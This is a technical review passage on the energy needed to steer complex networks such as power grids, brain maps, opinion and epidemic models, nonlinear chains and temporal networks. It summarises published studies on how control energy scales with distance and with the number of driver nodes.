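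*Controlling target brain regions by optimal selection of input nodes* (2024) examines a case closer to that of few inputs, with five drivers in a brain network. The energy again rose exponentially with the number of randomly chosen targets, and the paper concludes that control is practical only for a small number of them. The growth slowed somewhat when the targets belonged to one strongly connected group, with each additional region adding less to the logarithm of the energy than the one before.

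### Energy and distance

Even when the numbers of drivers and targets were fixed, the energies in these simulations varied by orders of magnitude depending on which nodes were randomly chosen. Klickstein and Sorrentino (2018), in *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks*, attributed much of this variation to distance, the number of links on the shortest path from driver to target.

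They began with a line that extends forever in both directions. Every node decays at rate δ and is linked to each neighbour with weight α in both directions. The only driver is node 0, and the only target is node ℓ. After a brief pulse of size 1 at the driver, the value of node ℓ at time t is e^(−δt) I_ℓ(2αt), where I_ℓ is a modified Bessel function:

I_ℓ(z) = (1/π) ∫₀^π e^(z cos θ) cos(ℓθ) dθ

(The paper prints 1/2π in place of 1/π, which is a misprint.) The Gramian entry adds up the squares of this response over time. Over a long horizon,

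**W_ℓℓ = ∫₀^∞ e^(−2δt) I_ℓ(2αt)² dt**

and moving node ℓ by one unit takes an energy of 1/W_ℓℓ if the other nodes may end anywhere. The next table gives this energy for links of weight 1.

| Distance from driver to target | Decay rate 3 | Decay rate 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 1,290 |
| 3 | 5,300 | 4.5 × 10⁶ |
| 5 | 320,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |

At a decay rate of 3, each extra link multiplies the energy by about eight. At a rate of 7, it multiplies it by 50 to 60. Over long distances, the factor per link approaches

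((δ + √(δ² − 4α²)) / 2α)²

which is 6.9 for the first column and 47 for the second. The energy rises faster with stronger damping because each node then forgets more of the signal before passing it on.

The infinite line also gives an approximate upper limit on the energy for larger networks, if all links have the same positive weight in both directions and all nodes decay at the same rate. In such a network, any node or link outside the shortest path can only add routes from driver to target, which raises W_ℓℓ and lowers the energy. At a given distance, a line that ends at the driver and the target therefore needs the most energy. The infinite line has extra routes that pass beyond these two nodes, so its energy is slightly below the strict limit. At distance 1 and decay rate 7, the exact limit is 1,344, while the infinite-line formula gives 1,288.

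Klickstein and Sorrentino compared the formula with the energy for every pair of nodes in three artificial networks of 300 nodes and in the North European power grid. In most cases, the formula came close to the highest energy at each distance. It underestimated the energy for a few pairs in the grid, which has many dead ends, and considerably overestimated it at long distances in a network where every node had three links. Most pairs needed about a tenth of the energy the formula gives.

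Parallel routes explain part of this difference. In an artificial network, having five or more equally short routes from driver to target reduced the energy to about that of a target one link closer. But the energy still varied widely among driver-target pairs with the same distance and a similar number of shortest routes, so longer routes probably matter too.

When several targets are chosen at random, the farthest ones usually account for most of the energy. At a decay rate of 7, moving a target five links away takes 2,800 times as much energy as moving one three links away, so one distant target can require more energy than all the others combined. Chen and Yong (2020), in *Optimizing target nodes selection for the control energy of directed complex networks*, kept the drivers fixed and searched for the best targets. The energy was lowest when the paths from drivers to targets were as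 short as possible. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that the longest control chains dominate the energy.

### Maps of the human brain

Alizadeh Darbandi, Fornito and Ghasemi (2024), in *The impact of input node placement*, applied the idea of distance to brain scans of seven healthy adults. They used the nerve fibres visible in each scan to build a network of 90 regions, with an average of 12 to 14 links per region and every link weighted 1. They then tried each region as the only driver.

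The farthest region was three links away from the best hubs, such as parts of the frontal lobe and the putamen, and five links away from some auditory and visual regions. In all seven brains, the farthest region was three links from the region they rated easiest to steer from and five links from the one they rated hardest. Their measure of energy differed between these two regions by a factor of about 400 to 4,000, depending on the person.

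These regions differed in number of links as well as distance. Those that consistently did well had 21 links on average, and those that did badly had fewer than two. At the same distance, networks with more groups of three linked regions, and hence more alternative routes, generally needed less energy.

With several drivers, their placement mattered more than their number of links. Drivers at 8 to 12 per cent of the regions were enough to put every region within one link of a driver, and the measured energy was then close to that of driving all 90 regions. Adding the best-connected regions one after another required 21 to 67 per cent for the same coverage, because the brain's hubs are mostly linked to each other and leave the periphery uncovered.

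The comparison with all 90 regions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the "energy" in this study is the trace of W, the measure that Pasqualetti and colleagues warned against. The trace is additive, so the value for 90 drivers is the sum of the values for each region alone. In any network, the best tenth of the nodes must therefore account for at least a tenth of the total, and a tenth looks close to the total on a scale that spans several orders of magnitude. Alizadeh Darbandi and colleagues chose the trace partly because W was too close to singular for them to compute the average energy reliably, which suggests that some directions remain very hard to reach.

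The model also appears to have no decay, so activity grows rapidly over the horizon, unlike in a brain. The results were calculated from the model, not measured by stimulating a region and observing where the brain's activity went. *Altered Driving Structures and Controllability Patterns of Brain Effective Networks* (2026), a study of patients with Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, states that its driver nodes are not "experimentally validated causal controllers of brain activity".

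### Long paths and crowded signals

Energies are high in the broadcaster's audience because many targets share one signal. Distance is not the cause, since every listener receives the signal directly.

Two targets at the same moderate distance from the driver can be impossible to control independently. On the infinite line with a decay rate of 7, moving either of the nodes three links from the driver takes 4.5 × 10⁶ units of energy, but no input can move them to different values, because the line is symmetric and both nodes always receive the same signal.

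Klickstein, Kafle and colleagues (2018), in *Energy Scaling with Control Distance in Complex Networks*, separated the two causes more systematically. They used a star with the driver at its centre and five arms of three nodes each. In each calculation, the targets were on different arms, all the same number of links from the centre. Their decay rates differed slightly so that the driver could steer them independently. The table shows how much the energy grew with each additional target, converted from the paper's slopes assuming base-10 logarithms.

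| Difference between decay rates | Targets 1 link away | Targets 2 links away | Targets 3 links away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,500-fold | 2,500-fold | 4,000-fold |
| 0.2 | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,300-fold |
| 0.5 | 320-fold | 250-fold | 500-fold |

Moving the targets farther from the driver raised the energy for the first target but had little effect on the growth in energy with each added target. That growth depended mainly on how similar the targets were. The test is small, with at most five targets, but it is the cleanest one because distance stays fixed while the number of targets changes.

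We can compare the effects of distance and crowding on a long line in which every node decays at rate 3, the links have weight 1 and the driver is at one end. The energy needed to steer the last node alone grows about 6.9-fold with each node added. The energy needed to reach the hardest state of the whole line grows 62-fold, according to the rate derived by Baggio and Zampieri. As the decay rate falls to 2, where the line is barely stable, the factor for distance approaches 1 but the factor for the whole line is still 34, so crowding then accounts for all of the exponential growth.

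In small-world networks, most nodes have few links, but any two nodes are only a few steps apart, and distances grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of nodes. Suppose that every node has at most six links, each of weight 1 and running in both directions, and decays at rate 7, which is enough to keep any such network stable. Suppose also that the node farthest from the only driver is 5 links away in a network of 1,000 nodes and 10 links away in a network of a million. By the limit for a line, moving any single node by one unit then takes at most about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ units of energy in the smaller network and about 4 × 10¹⁸ in the larger one. This limit grows by less than the cube of the increase in network size, so its growth is not exponential.

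For steering every node of the same networks, the test by Baggio, Pasqualetti and Zampieri gives a lower bound on the worst-case energy that grows by a factor of at least 7/6 with each added node. From 1,000 nodes to a million, this bound rises by a factor of more than 10^66,000. Short paths therefore keep individual targets practical to steer but do not stop the energy for the whole network from growing exponentially. The diameter theorem supports this, since it shows that a short diameter can make exponential growth unavoidable.

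Distance can also raise the energy without any crowding. In the one-way chain where each link halves the signal, W is diagonal, so leaving the other nodes' final states free does not reduce the energy. The energy is high only because the signal weakens along the chain.

If the targets are too far away, the operator can feed the existing signal into the network closer to them. In the halving chain, connecting the signal directly to the last of ten nodes reduces the energy needed to steer that node from 262,144 to less than 1. If one signal has to steer too many targets, moving it closer does not help much, because it still has to produce several different results. The operator then needs more independent signals or fewer targets.

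## How the energy is spread over target states in real networks

Few operators need to reach the one state that takes the most energy, so it matters how many of the other states they can reach with the energy they have. Moving the network one unit along an eigenvector of W, or principal direction, takes energy equal to 1 divided by the corresponding eigenvalue. In *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks*, Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015) calculated these energies for maps of real networks with every node as a driver, with a single driver, and with intermediate numbers of drivers.

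### The maps and the assumed dynamics

The maps cover infrastructure (air routes, the internet and power grids), social life (an Israeli social network, an online forum, emails, and phone calls between countries) and biology (human protein interactions, the metabolism of *C. elegans*, the cat's cortex, and human brain regions that are active together).

A map shows which nodes are linked but not how their values change over time, so Yan and colleagues had to assume a rule for that. In their model, every link has the same weight in both directions, and each node has a self-loop of weight

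a_ii = −(δ + total weight of the node's links), with δ = 0.25

This is the model from the 2012 study by Yan, Ren and colleagues, with a slower decay rate δ. The self-loops make every map stable. In a connected network, the pattern in which all nodes have the same value decays slowest, at rate 0.25. The time horizon is infinite, so extra time cannot lower the energies.

### Every node as a driver

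If every node is a driver, the principal directions are the eigenvectors of A, and reaching a target of length one along any of them takes energy equal to twice that direction's decay rate. Moving all nodes together takes the least energy, 2δ, or 0.5. The direction that requires the most energy mainly moves the largest hub away from its neighbours. If all links have weight 1 and the largest hub has 1,000 of them, this takes between about 2,000 and 4,000.

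In many networks with hubs, the number of nodes with k links falls roughly as k^(−γ). Earlier work suggests that the decay rates follow the same power law, in which case the energies do too, so most directions take little energy and a few take much more. From this, Yan and colleagues estimate that the worst-case energy grows with the number of nodes n as n^(1/(γ−1)), which is slower than n for any γ above 2. For γ = 3, the worst-case energy is only ten times as large in a network with 100 times as many nodes.

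The energies calculated from the maps fit this estimate. For air routes, the internet, the Israeli social network, the online forum and protein interactions, the energies follow a power law and reach at most about 10⁴. The US power grid and the brain map have no very large hubs, and their energies are at most about 20.

### One driver

One signal can separate only patterns that decay at different rates, so in the published version Yan and colleagues require the eigenvalues of A to be distinct. Let r₁, …, rₙ be the decay rates, and let v_i be the driver's entry in the i-th eigenvector of A. With these eigenvectors as axes, the entries of W are v_i v_j / (r_i + r_j), as in the formula of Baggio and Zampieri. This formula is exact, but the rest of the derivation is approximate. Yan and colleagues treat the factors v_i v_j as a minor correction, because they are typically of order 1/n, and work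 with the matrix of entries 1/(r_i + r_j). Since no v_i is larger than 1, dropping these factors cannot overstate the worst-case energy.

They also assume that the decay rates are equally spaced. They argue that this is reasonable for intermediate γ because the estimated rates are evenly spaced both for γ near 0 and for very large γ. This is doubtful for ordinary networks with hubs. With γ = 3 and 1,000 nodes, their estimate of the rates gives a gap of about 9 between the two fastest patterns and 0.0005 between the two slowest.

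They derive from equal gaps that, at high energies, the number of principal directions with energy near E falls as 1/E, and that the worst-case energy grows as e^n. With a 1/E density, each factor of ten in energy contains about the same number of directions. Suppose the energies of a 100-node network are spread evenly over 150 orders of magnitude. About four directions then require less than a million units of energy, and about eight require less than a trillion.

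Here e^n means exponential growth in general, not a factor of 2.7 per node. If the decay rates are 1, 2, 3, …, the matrix with entries 1/(r_i + r_j) is almost the Hilbert matrix, and each added node multiplies the worst-case energy by about 34. In the worst case, a network of 100 nodes then needs about 10¹⁵⁰ units of energy. Baggio and Zampieri found an exact growth rate that does not require evenly spaced decay rates.

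Yan and colleagues compared their prediction with energies calculated for nine real networks, including a sample of the airline network, the internet of 1997, a power grid used for testing, contacts at a conference and the cat's cortex. The energies span more than a hundred orders of magnitude, and the largest plotted values lie between roughly 10¹²⁰ and 10²⁷⁰, depending on the network. The share of directions that require more than a given energy falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of that energy, as expected for a density of 1/E. The fit is only approximate, but errors in the equal-gap assumption hardly matter for the practical conclusion, because 10⁸⁰ units of energy would be as impossible to supply as 10¹²⁰.

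For random networks, the spread of energies can be derived without assuming equal gaps. Preciado and Rahimian (2016), in *Controllability Gramian Spectra of Random Networks*, use random matrix theory to calculate the moments of W's eigenvalue distribution, and in some cases the whole distribution.

### Bands of energy

A simple example shows what to expect between these extremes. Suppose 100 nodes are divided into separate one-way chains of equal length, with a driver at the head of each chain and links that halve the signal. With 20 drivers, each chain has five nodes, and moving them takes 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 units of energy, in order from the driver. The 100 principal directions therefore form five bands of 20, and all directions in a band take the same energy. With 10 drivers, there are ten bands of 10, and the highest takes 262,144 units. With one driver, each direction is its own band,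 and the highest takes 4 × 10⁵⁹ units.

Yan and colleagues calculated that the energies in connected networks form similar bands, although each band has some width. There were two bands when half the nodes were drivers, four when a quarter were, and five when a fifth were, so the number of bands is about n/m for n nodes and m drivers. The lowest band contains about m directions, and its upper edge hardly depends on m. An operator with ten independent signals therefore has about ten directions that take little energy, and the rest take much more.

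The logarithm of the energy rises by about the same amount from each band to the next, so the worst-case energy grows as e^(n/m), again with an unspecified rate. If this holds, doubling the number of drivers reduces the worst-case energy to about its square root, for example from 10⁶⁰ to 10³⁰.

The theorem of Pasqualetti and colleagues makes the bands plausible, although Yan and colleagues did not prove that they exist. In the theorem's proof, each round of signals adds at most m new directions, which leads to the same exponent n/m. Calculations for six real networks, including the North European power grid, the online forum and the metabolism of *C. elegans*, agreed with the prediction for up to about 50 nodes per driver.

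Yan and colleagues tested which network features matter by randomly rewiring each network while keeping every node's number of links. This removes clusters of closely linked nodes and any tendency of hubs to link to other hubs. The energies still followed the predictions, so they concluded that clusters and similar features have only a minor influence. Pasqualetti and colleagues found that clusters can help considerably, but only when enough driver nodes are on the boundaries between them.

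### How much depends on the assumed dynamics

The wiring is the only observed data in these studies. The control energies are calculated from that wiring and from assumed decay rates and link weights, not measured by steering a real airline network or cat's cortex.

Comparing these assumptions with those common in brain research shows their influence. Karrer, Kim and colleagues (2019) used brain scans of ten healthy adults in *A practical guide to methodological considerations in the controllability of structural brain networks*. They divide all link weights by the sum of the map's largest eigenvalue and a constant, usually 1, then let every region decay at rate 1. In the model of Yan and colleagues, by contrast, nodes with more links decay faster. A node with 100 links of weight 1 has a self-loop of −100.25, compared with −1.25 for a node with one such link.

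When every node is a driver, this choice of self-loops determines the result. Under the brain researchers' rule, no pattern of a symmetric network decays faster than at rate 2, so reaching a target of length one takes at most 4 units of energy, however large the hubs are. The power law that Yan and colleagues found in this case therefore depends on both their self-loops and the wiring.

The exponential growth with few drivers is less sensitive to such choices, because the theorem covers any stable symmetric network in which enough patterns fade quickly. For the same reason, the test on maps of real networks was not very demanding. Yan and colleagues ruled out the main exceptions in advance by making every link symmetric, because a network with equal weights in both directions cannot temporarily amplify a signal or, in this model, oscillate. A real metabolic network or power grid might behave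 differently, and only measurements of its dynamics could show whether it does.

Karrer and colleagues note that the brain models also assume linear dynamics, links that do not change over time and no noise. The time horizon is in arbitrary units even when the brain states come from measurements, so the energies have no physical scale. They also warn that small and medium-sized sets of drivers can cause large numerical errors, and recommend checking that the error stays below 10⁻⁶.

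### Power, opinion and epidemic models

The examples of Pasqualetti and colleagues use dynamics specific to each field.

| Example | Nodes | State of a node | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid (a standard test system) | 118 | Phase angle of a generator | A generator at every node, little inertia compared with damping, time step of 10⁻⁷ |
| Opinions in a bibliography network | 86 | A person's opinion | Everyone moves to a weighted average of opinions, with random weights |
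| Epidemic on a social network | 105 | Probability of infection | Few infections so far, random infection and recovery rates, time step of 0.01 |

In each example, they increased the number of drivers from one to all nodes and compared three ways of placing them: at random, to maximise the trace of W, and by their own method. Their method repeatedly splits the cluster that is hardest to control in two and puts drivers on the new boundary. It finds each split with a standard technique based on an eigenvector of the network's Laplacian matrix.

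In all three examples, the worst-case energy fell abruptly once the number of drivers passed a threshold. Pasqualetti and colleagues compare this drop with the sudden change from failure to success in Sun and Motter's simulations. Their own method needed less energy than the other two, especially when there were many drivers. This evidence for placing drivers on boundaries is modest because it comes from one network of each kind, and two of the networks had random weights or rates.

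Another limitation is that, in the epidemic model, part of the improvement from adding the first few drivers comes from the short time horizon. The model is unstable, so the analysis used a finite horizon of half as many steps as there are nodes. A single driver can then send only about 52 signals, too few to span the 105 dimensions of the state, so some targets cannot be reached with any amount of energy.

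In the power and opinion models, moving the state in one direction, a shift of every node by the same amount, takes almost no energy. Such a shift never fades, so the operator can build it up with tiny signals over a long time, and the energy approaches zero as the horizon gets longer. Pasqualetti and colleagues exclude this direction when they calculate the worst-case energy. A campaigner who only wants to shift everyone's opinion by the same amount would need much less energy than that worst case.

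### Random and chosen targets

The average energy needed to reach a random target grows exponentially, as the worst-case energy does, because this average, trace(W⁻¹)/n, is at least 1/n of the worst case.

A few extreme cases can make an average high, so typical targets matter too. Suppose a network has 100 nodes and a worst-case energy of 10¹². Almost every random target has at least a small component in the direction that requires the most energy. The square of that component averages about 0.01 and exceeds 0.0045 for half of all random targets, so at least half require more than 4.5 × 10⁹ units of energy. At most about one in 4,000 requires less than 1,000 units.

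The objection is much stronger when the operator chooses the target. In the model of Yan and colleagues, suppose that someone wants to raise the average of all nodes through a single driver and does not mind how the individual nodes differ. If we add up the equations of all the nodes, the link terms cancel, because whatever one node gains from a link the other loses. The sum s of all the values then follows

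ds/dt = −δ s + u

whatever the map looks like. Over a long horizon, raising s from zero takes an energy of 2δs². To raise the average by one unit, s must reach n, so the energy is 0.5n². This is 5,000 units for 100 nodes and 500,000 for 1,000 nodes. It grows as the square of the network's size, whereas reaching the hardest pattern takes exponentially growing energy in the same network with the same driver.

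How useful a few inputs are therefore depends on whether the operator's goals lie in directions that require little energy. Yan and colleagues point out that many systems, such as the networks that regulate genes or control movement, need to work only within a few dimensions. They also suggest that the directions requiring a lot of energy could naturally protect systems from undesirable states.

Such protection would be limited, because the energies are calculated for particular drivers, and a disturbance that enters at other nodes may reach the same state with little energy. However, a stable network returns to rest by itself, so it does not stay in an unwanted state for long.

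### Accepting a near miss

An operator may also save energy by not reaching the target exactly, but this helps little when the target is random. Suppose a network of 100 nodes has 10 drivers, and the operator has only enough energy to move the state along the 10 directions in the lowest band. On average, these directions contain a tenth of the squared length of a random target. The nearest reachable state is then still about 0.95 away from a target of length one, hardly closer than the rest state. Getting within 0.1 of a typical random target would require about 99 of the 100 directions.

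For a target that is partly easy and partly hard to reach, a near miss can save a great deal. We can extend the earlier example of the 10-node halving chain, where the target moves every node equally and has length one. Each node has to move by 1/√10, so the exact energy is

(1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹) / 10 = 34,952.5

Three quarters of this energy goes into the last node. The table shows the energy needed if the operator leaves some nodes at rest. The last column gives the least energy needed to bring the network equally close to the target when the operator can choose which nodes fall short and by how much.

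| Nodes left at rest | Distance from the target | Energy | Least energy for this distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34,950 | 34,950 |
| The last one | 0.32 | 8,740 | 3,820 |
| The last two | 0.45 | 2,185 | 890 |
| The last five | 0.71 | 34 | 14 |

The lowest-energy compromise moves every node part of the way to its target, and nodes near the driver get closer to their targets than distant ones do. Leaving the last five nodes, half of the total, at rest divides the energy by about 1,000. This may be good enough for a campaigner who wants to persuade as many people as possible, but it is useless to someone who needs to persuade the last person in the chain.

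The savings in the table also come with large errors. If the final state must be within 0.1 of the target, the best compromise takes about 20,300 units, a saving of 42 per cent. Small tolerances do not remove the exponential growth, because if the chain gets longer and the permitted error stays at 0.1, at least some of the distant nodes still have to move, and each added link increases the energy needed to move them.

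### Inferring the state from a few sensors

The same numbers measure how well an observer can work out the state of a network from a few of its nodes. Yan and colleagues assume that each sensor reads one node continuously, with random noise of variance 1, and that no further inputs enter the network. The observer knows the map and the dynamics, and tries to reconstruct the state x at the moment the readings began.

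The best unbiased estimate has an error that varies with direction. If the network is symmetric and the sensors sit on the same nodes as the drivers, the variance of the error in a direction x of length one is

x' W⁻¹ x

This equals the minimum control energy for that direction. A state that takes a lot of energy to reach through a set of nodes is therefore also hard to infer from readings of those nodes. In a directed network, the equality holds between observing the network and controlling it with all links reversed.

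The two listeners from the first section, who keep 50 and 60 per cent of their opinions from day to day, illustrate this. Suppose that the broadcaster has stopped transmitting and that a daily poll reports only the sum of their opinions, with an error of variance 1. After a long series of polls, the estimate of their initial opinions has a variance of 0.35 in the direction where the two move together and 68 in the direction where they move apart. The second variance is a standard deviation of about 8, so the polls could easily miss an initial difference of several units between the two opinions.

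Yan and colleagues checked the result on a three-node network with one sensor by simulating 5,000 series of noisy readings from the same initial state. The estimation errors formed an elongated cloud that matched the ellipsoid calculated from the formula. Their control results also apply directly to estimation in larger networks, so the largest variance grows exponentially with the number of nodes per sensor.

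Prior knowledge can help an observer estimate the network's state. If he already knows that the listeners' opinions never differ by more than one unit, he can reject most of the states that fit the polls, although the polls then add little to what he knew. Placing sensors on nodes other than the drivers can also help. If an operator drives and measures the network through the same few nodes, the states that take the most energy to reach are also the ones he is least able to confirm the network has reached.

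## Networks that are nonlinear, change over time or are steered by feedback

The theorems and most of the simulations assume a linear network with fixed links and an operator who plans every signal in advance. Few real networks are like this. Nonlinear dynamics can remove the exponential growth in control energy for some targets and worsen it for others. Links that change over time can lower the energy enormously without stopping its growth, and feedback through the same drivers cannot bring it below the minimum.

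### What the linear model says near a resting state

Suppose a nonlinear network, dx/dt = F(x) + B u, rests at x* when there is no input. Close to x*, F is almost linear, and the matrix A contains its slopes, which measure how strongly a small change in one node affects the rate of change of another. If the linear network with this A is controllable, then by a standard theorem an operator can steer the nonlinear network to every state in some region around x*. For a target at a very small distance ε from x*, the energy is close to ε² times the linear network's energy for a target at distance 1 in the same direction.

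The higher the control energy, the smaller ε must be for the linear formula to hold. If E is the worst-case energy, the input that reaches the hardest target at distance ε has a norm of ε√E, and it can carry the state roughly that far from x* along the way. If the slopes change noticeably once the state is one unit from x*, the linear formula is reliable only for ε well below 1/√E, which is a millionth of a unit for E = 10¹². The linear model is therefore least informative about movements of ordinary size in the directions where it predicts the highest energies. Cornelius, Kath and Motter object to linear network control for a similar reason in *Realistic Control of Network Dynamics* (2013), citing the long detours that Sun and Motter found.

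Duan and colleagues defend the linear model on the grounds that the type of nonlinearity and its parameters are usually hard to determine in large systems, and that results for one nonlinear system may not hold for another.

The counting argument behind the theorem of Pasqualetti and colleagues also fails in nonlinear networks. It relies on the last few signals reaching only a flat subspace, but here they reach a curved surface, which may bend towards the target.

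### Switching between resting states

*Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"* (2011) points out that a linear network has at most one stable resting state if its matrix A is invertible. Nonlinear networks can have several. Each has a basin of attraction, the set of states from which the network moves to that resting state by itself. To switch the network to another resting state, an operator only has to push it into that state's basin.

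The smallest example is a single node with

dx/dt = x − x³ + u

A node with stable resting states at −1 and 1 could represent a person who settles firmly on one side of a question or the other. The boundary between the two states' basins is at 0. To move the node from −1 to 1, an operator has to push it just past 0, after which it moves to 1 and stays there without further input. If the operator has plenty of time, this takes barely more than 1 unit of energy.

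Now put such nodes in a one-way chain. The signal enters the first node, and each later node is also pulled towards its predecessor with strength c:

dx_i/dt = x_i − x_i³ + c (x_(i−1) − x_i)

All nodes start at −1. If c is above 1/4, a node whose predecessor has settled at 1 has only one resting state, 1, so it moves there too. One push at the first node then flips a chain of any length. If c is below 1/4, a node can stay unflipped even when its predecessor is at 1, and the operator has to drive the first node far beyond 1 to flip the distant ones.

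| Nodes to flip | Energy for c = 0.5 | Minimum energy for c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 3,100 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 1 | 5 × 10⁴² |

With weak links, the energy grows much faster than exponentially. The first node's value has to exceed 7.5 to flip the third node, and about 2,100 to flip the fourth. Most real nodes cannot reach such values, so there may be no signal that can flip the later ones.

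The linear model does not capture how easily the chain with strong links switches. Near −1, each link passes on only a fifth of a small steady signal. By the linear formula, moving the tenth node by 0.01 takes at least 1.5 × 10⁹ units of energy, but flipping it completely actually takes about 1 unit.

But this chain's only stable resting states are all nodes at −1 and all nodes at 1, so the operator cannot flip the third node alone and have it stay flipped. In this example, the strong links that let one push spread also eliminate the other resting states.

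### Pushes in models of real networks

The edges of the basins are hard to find in a large network because mapping them by sampling takes computing time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Cornelius and colleagues avoid this by simulating the network forward and finding when it comes closest to the desired resting state. They then calculate which small, permitted change to the present state would bring it closer at that moment, and repeat this until the simulated network settles into the desired state. The operator applies only the sum of these changes, once. Their method's computing time grows roughly as n^2.5.

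They tested the method on three models:

| Model | What the operator may change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling in leukaemic T cells, 60 nodes | 31 of the nodes | 67 per cent of 10,000 cancerous or precancerous states return to normal cell death |
| New England power grid, 10 generators | Generator frequencies, but not phases | 27 of 43 faults that would break synchrony no longer do so |
| Memory network of 64 oscillators storing seven letters | Only the "off" pixels of the current letter | Every tested transition ends at the next letter or close to it |

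When Cornelius and colleagues kept only the largest changes in the T-cell pushes, changing an average of 3.4 nodes was enough to rescue the same states, and changing two nodes was enough in over 13 per cent of all cases. On random networks where they knew that a permitted push existed, the method always found one. Many of the failures in the table may therefore have no permitted push that works.

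These results give the number of nodes pushed and the number of successes, but not the input energy. The push changes the state instantaneously, whereas in continuous time, moving a node by d within a short time τ takes energy of about d²/τ. The study also does not examine how the number of nodes that must be pushed grows with network size.

Laboratory experiments on cells provide evidence that a few inputs can switch a large network from one state to another. Cornelius and colleagues cite experiments that turned mature cells back into stem cells, at first by keeping specific genes overactive and later with only a temporary supply of a few proteins. They think the success of the temporary treatment suggests that the stem-cell state had remained stable, or nearly so, and that the cells only had to be pushed into its basin of attraction.

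Li and Liu note that many practical tasks have this form, such as moving a cell from a diseased to a healthy state. They also report that Rozum and Albert compared three kinds of model of a cell-cycle switch, from simple on/off logic to detailed reactions, and found that the control strategies largely agreed. The exact equations may therefore matter less for this kind of control than for steering a network to an arbitrary state.

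### Which nodes matter

The linear theory can also lead to the wrong choice of driver nodes. Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, tested this on 43 real networks of plants and their pollinators. In their nonlinear model, all species collapse when the benefit they draw from each other becomes too small, and they do not recover when conditions improve. They then held the abundance of one pollinator at a fixed level and raised the benefit until the whole community recovered. They rated a pollinator as more important if the community recovered at a lower level of benefit.

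For comparison, they treated the same networks as linear and calculated how often each species appeared in 1,000 randomly chosen minimum sets of drivers. In most networks the two ratings were negatively correlated. Well-connected pollinators were the best at restoring the community but were mostly absent from the minimum driver sets. The two ratings agreed strongly in only one network, which had just six pollinators.

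In an 81-gene part of a yeast gene network, several genes had a probability of over 80 per cent of belonging to a minimum driver set, but holding any one of them at a high level of activity could not restore the network after a collapse.

This is good evidence against using driver sets to decide where to intervene in such systems. It is weaker evidence about control energy, because Jiang and Lai's linear rating does not use the Gramian and concerns reaching every state, whereas their nonlinear rating concerns a single recovery. Their linear model also has no self-loops, the omission that Cowan and colleagues criticised. In one of the networks, 38 pollinators are linked only to 11 plants, so the linear model needs at least 27 drivers. If the model included a different decay rate for each species, one signal would be enough.

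The nonlinear half of the study is an example of control with few inputs. Once conditions are good enough, maintaining one well-chosen species brings back all the others.

### Links that change by themselves

The hub of the three-node star cannot steer its two leaves independently. But if the link to one leaf is active first and the link to the other later, the hub can send each leaf a different signal. *The fundamental advantages of temporal networks* (Li, Cornelius and colleagues, 2016) extends this idea to networks that pass through a series of snapshots, each with its own fixed links and linear dynamics.

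Li and colleagues analyzed records of face-to-face contacts among 113 conference participants, with a fifth of the participants as drivers. The series of snapshots became controllable after 71 snapshots, or about 20 hours. To get a controllable static network, they had to merge 185 snapshots, covering more than two days.

The differences in energy were much larger. For an artificial network of 20 nodes with two snapshots lasting 10⁻⁶ time units each, the average energy was more than 130 orders of magnitude lower than for the static network made by merging the two snapshots. For a network of 34 nodes based on recorded wireless traffic, with one driver, the difference was 274 orders of magnitude.

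Such differences come largely from the extremely short horizon. With one driver and a very short horizon T, the worst-case energy of a static network grows as 1/T^(2n−1), as in the exact chain formula. A second snapshot provides nearly twice as many directions at each power of T, which roughly halves the exponent, from 67 to about 35 for 34 nodes. At T = 10⁻⁶, this alone lowers the energy by about 190 orders of magnitude but leaves a factor of about 10²¹⁰. In the wireless network, the path to a nearby target shortened from a length of about 10⁶⁴ to about 10³⁵, but neither path is usable.

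A later paper by Li, Cornelius and colleagues (2017), *Control energy scaling in temporal networks*, derives an effective Gramian for the whole series of snapshots, so the energy formula keeps its form. It finds that the first and last snapshots largely determine how the energy depends on snapshot duration. If every pattern grows without control input in the last snapshot, the worst-case energy falls exponentially as the snapshots get longer. If some pattern decays there, the worst-case energy can level off instead. The numerical checks use networks of 8 and 20 nodes with one driver, and they test how energy scales with time rather than with the number of nodes.

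In discrete time, worst-case control energy still grows exponentially with network size when the links change at every step, provided each snapshot is symmetric and all its eigenvalues are at most μ in absolute value, with μ below 1. Each step then shrinks old signals to at most μ times their size, as in a fixed network of this kind, so the counting argument and the lower bound for stable symmetric networks still hold. With 100 nodes, one driver and μ = 0.9, some target takes at least 2.2 × 10⁸ units of energy, however the links change. The bound applies to any series of snapshots fixed in advance, but not when an operator can choose the series to suit the target.

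### Switching the links on purpose

In *Tempological Control of Network Dynamics*, Zhang and Cornelius (2025) study an operator who steers a network by choosing its links, without sending any signals. The operator has a set of available snapshots and a function V that measures how far the network is from the target. At each moment, the operator activates the snapshot that would lower V fastest.

Their main example is a set of oscillators that should all reach the same phase. Some links pull phases together and others push them apart, and the researchers ensured that no single snapshot could keep the oscillators synchronised. In networks of 10 nodes, the success rate was zero with one snapshot and approached 100 per cent as they added more, even with many repulsive links. In tests with 20 nodes and 10 snapshots, each set of snapshots usually worked from almost every starting state or from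 almost none.

Here the input energy is zero by definition, since u = 0. But the operator needs to know the state of every node and be able to rearrange links throughout the network, which is far more access than a few driver nodes provide.

The number of snapshots needed can also become a problem. Zhang and Cornelius show that, at any given state, the rates at which random snapshots change V approximately follow a normal distribution, so a larger set is more likely to contain one that lowers V. In their test at one state of a 100-node network, about 97 per cent of sets of 500 snapshots contained such a snapshot when 80 per cent of links were repulsive, but only about 19 per cent did when 90 per cent were repulsive.

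When most links are repulsive, the average snapshot moves such a state away from the target. If the number of links per node stays the same, the distance between this average and zero, measured in standard deviations, grows as √n. The number of random snapshots needed to find a favourable one then grows exponentially with n. Extrapolating from the 19 per cent figure gives roughly 10¹¹ snapshots for a 400-node network in a similar state. This isn't a strict requirement, because V can rise temporarily before control succeeds, but it suggests that a large network may need an unrealistic number of link arrangements.

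### Feedback through the same drivers

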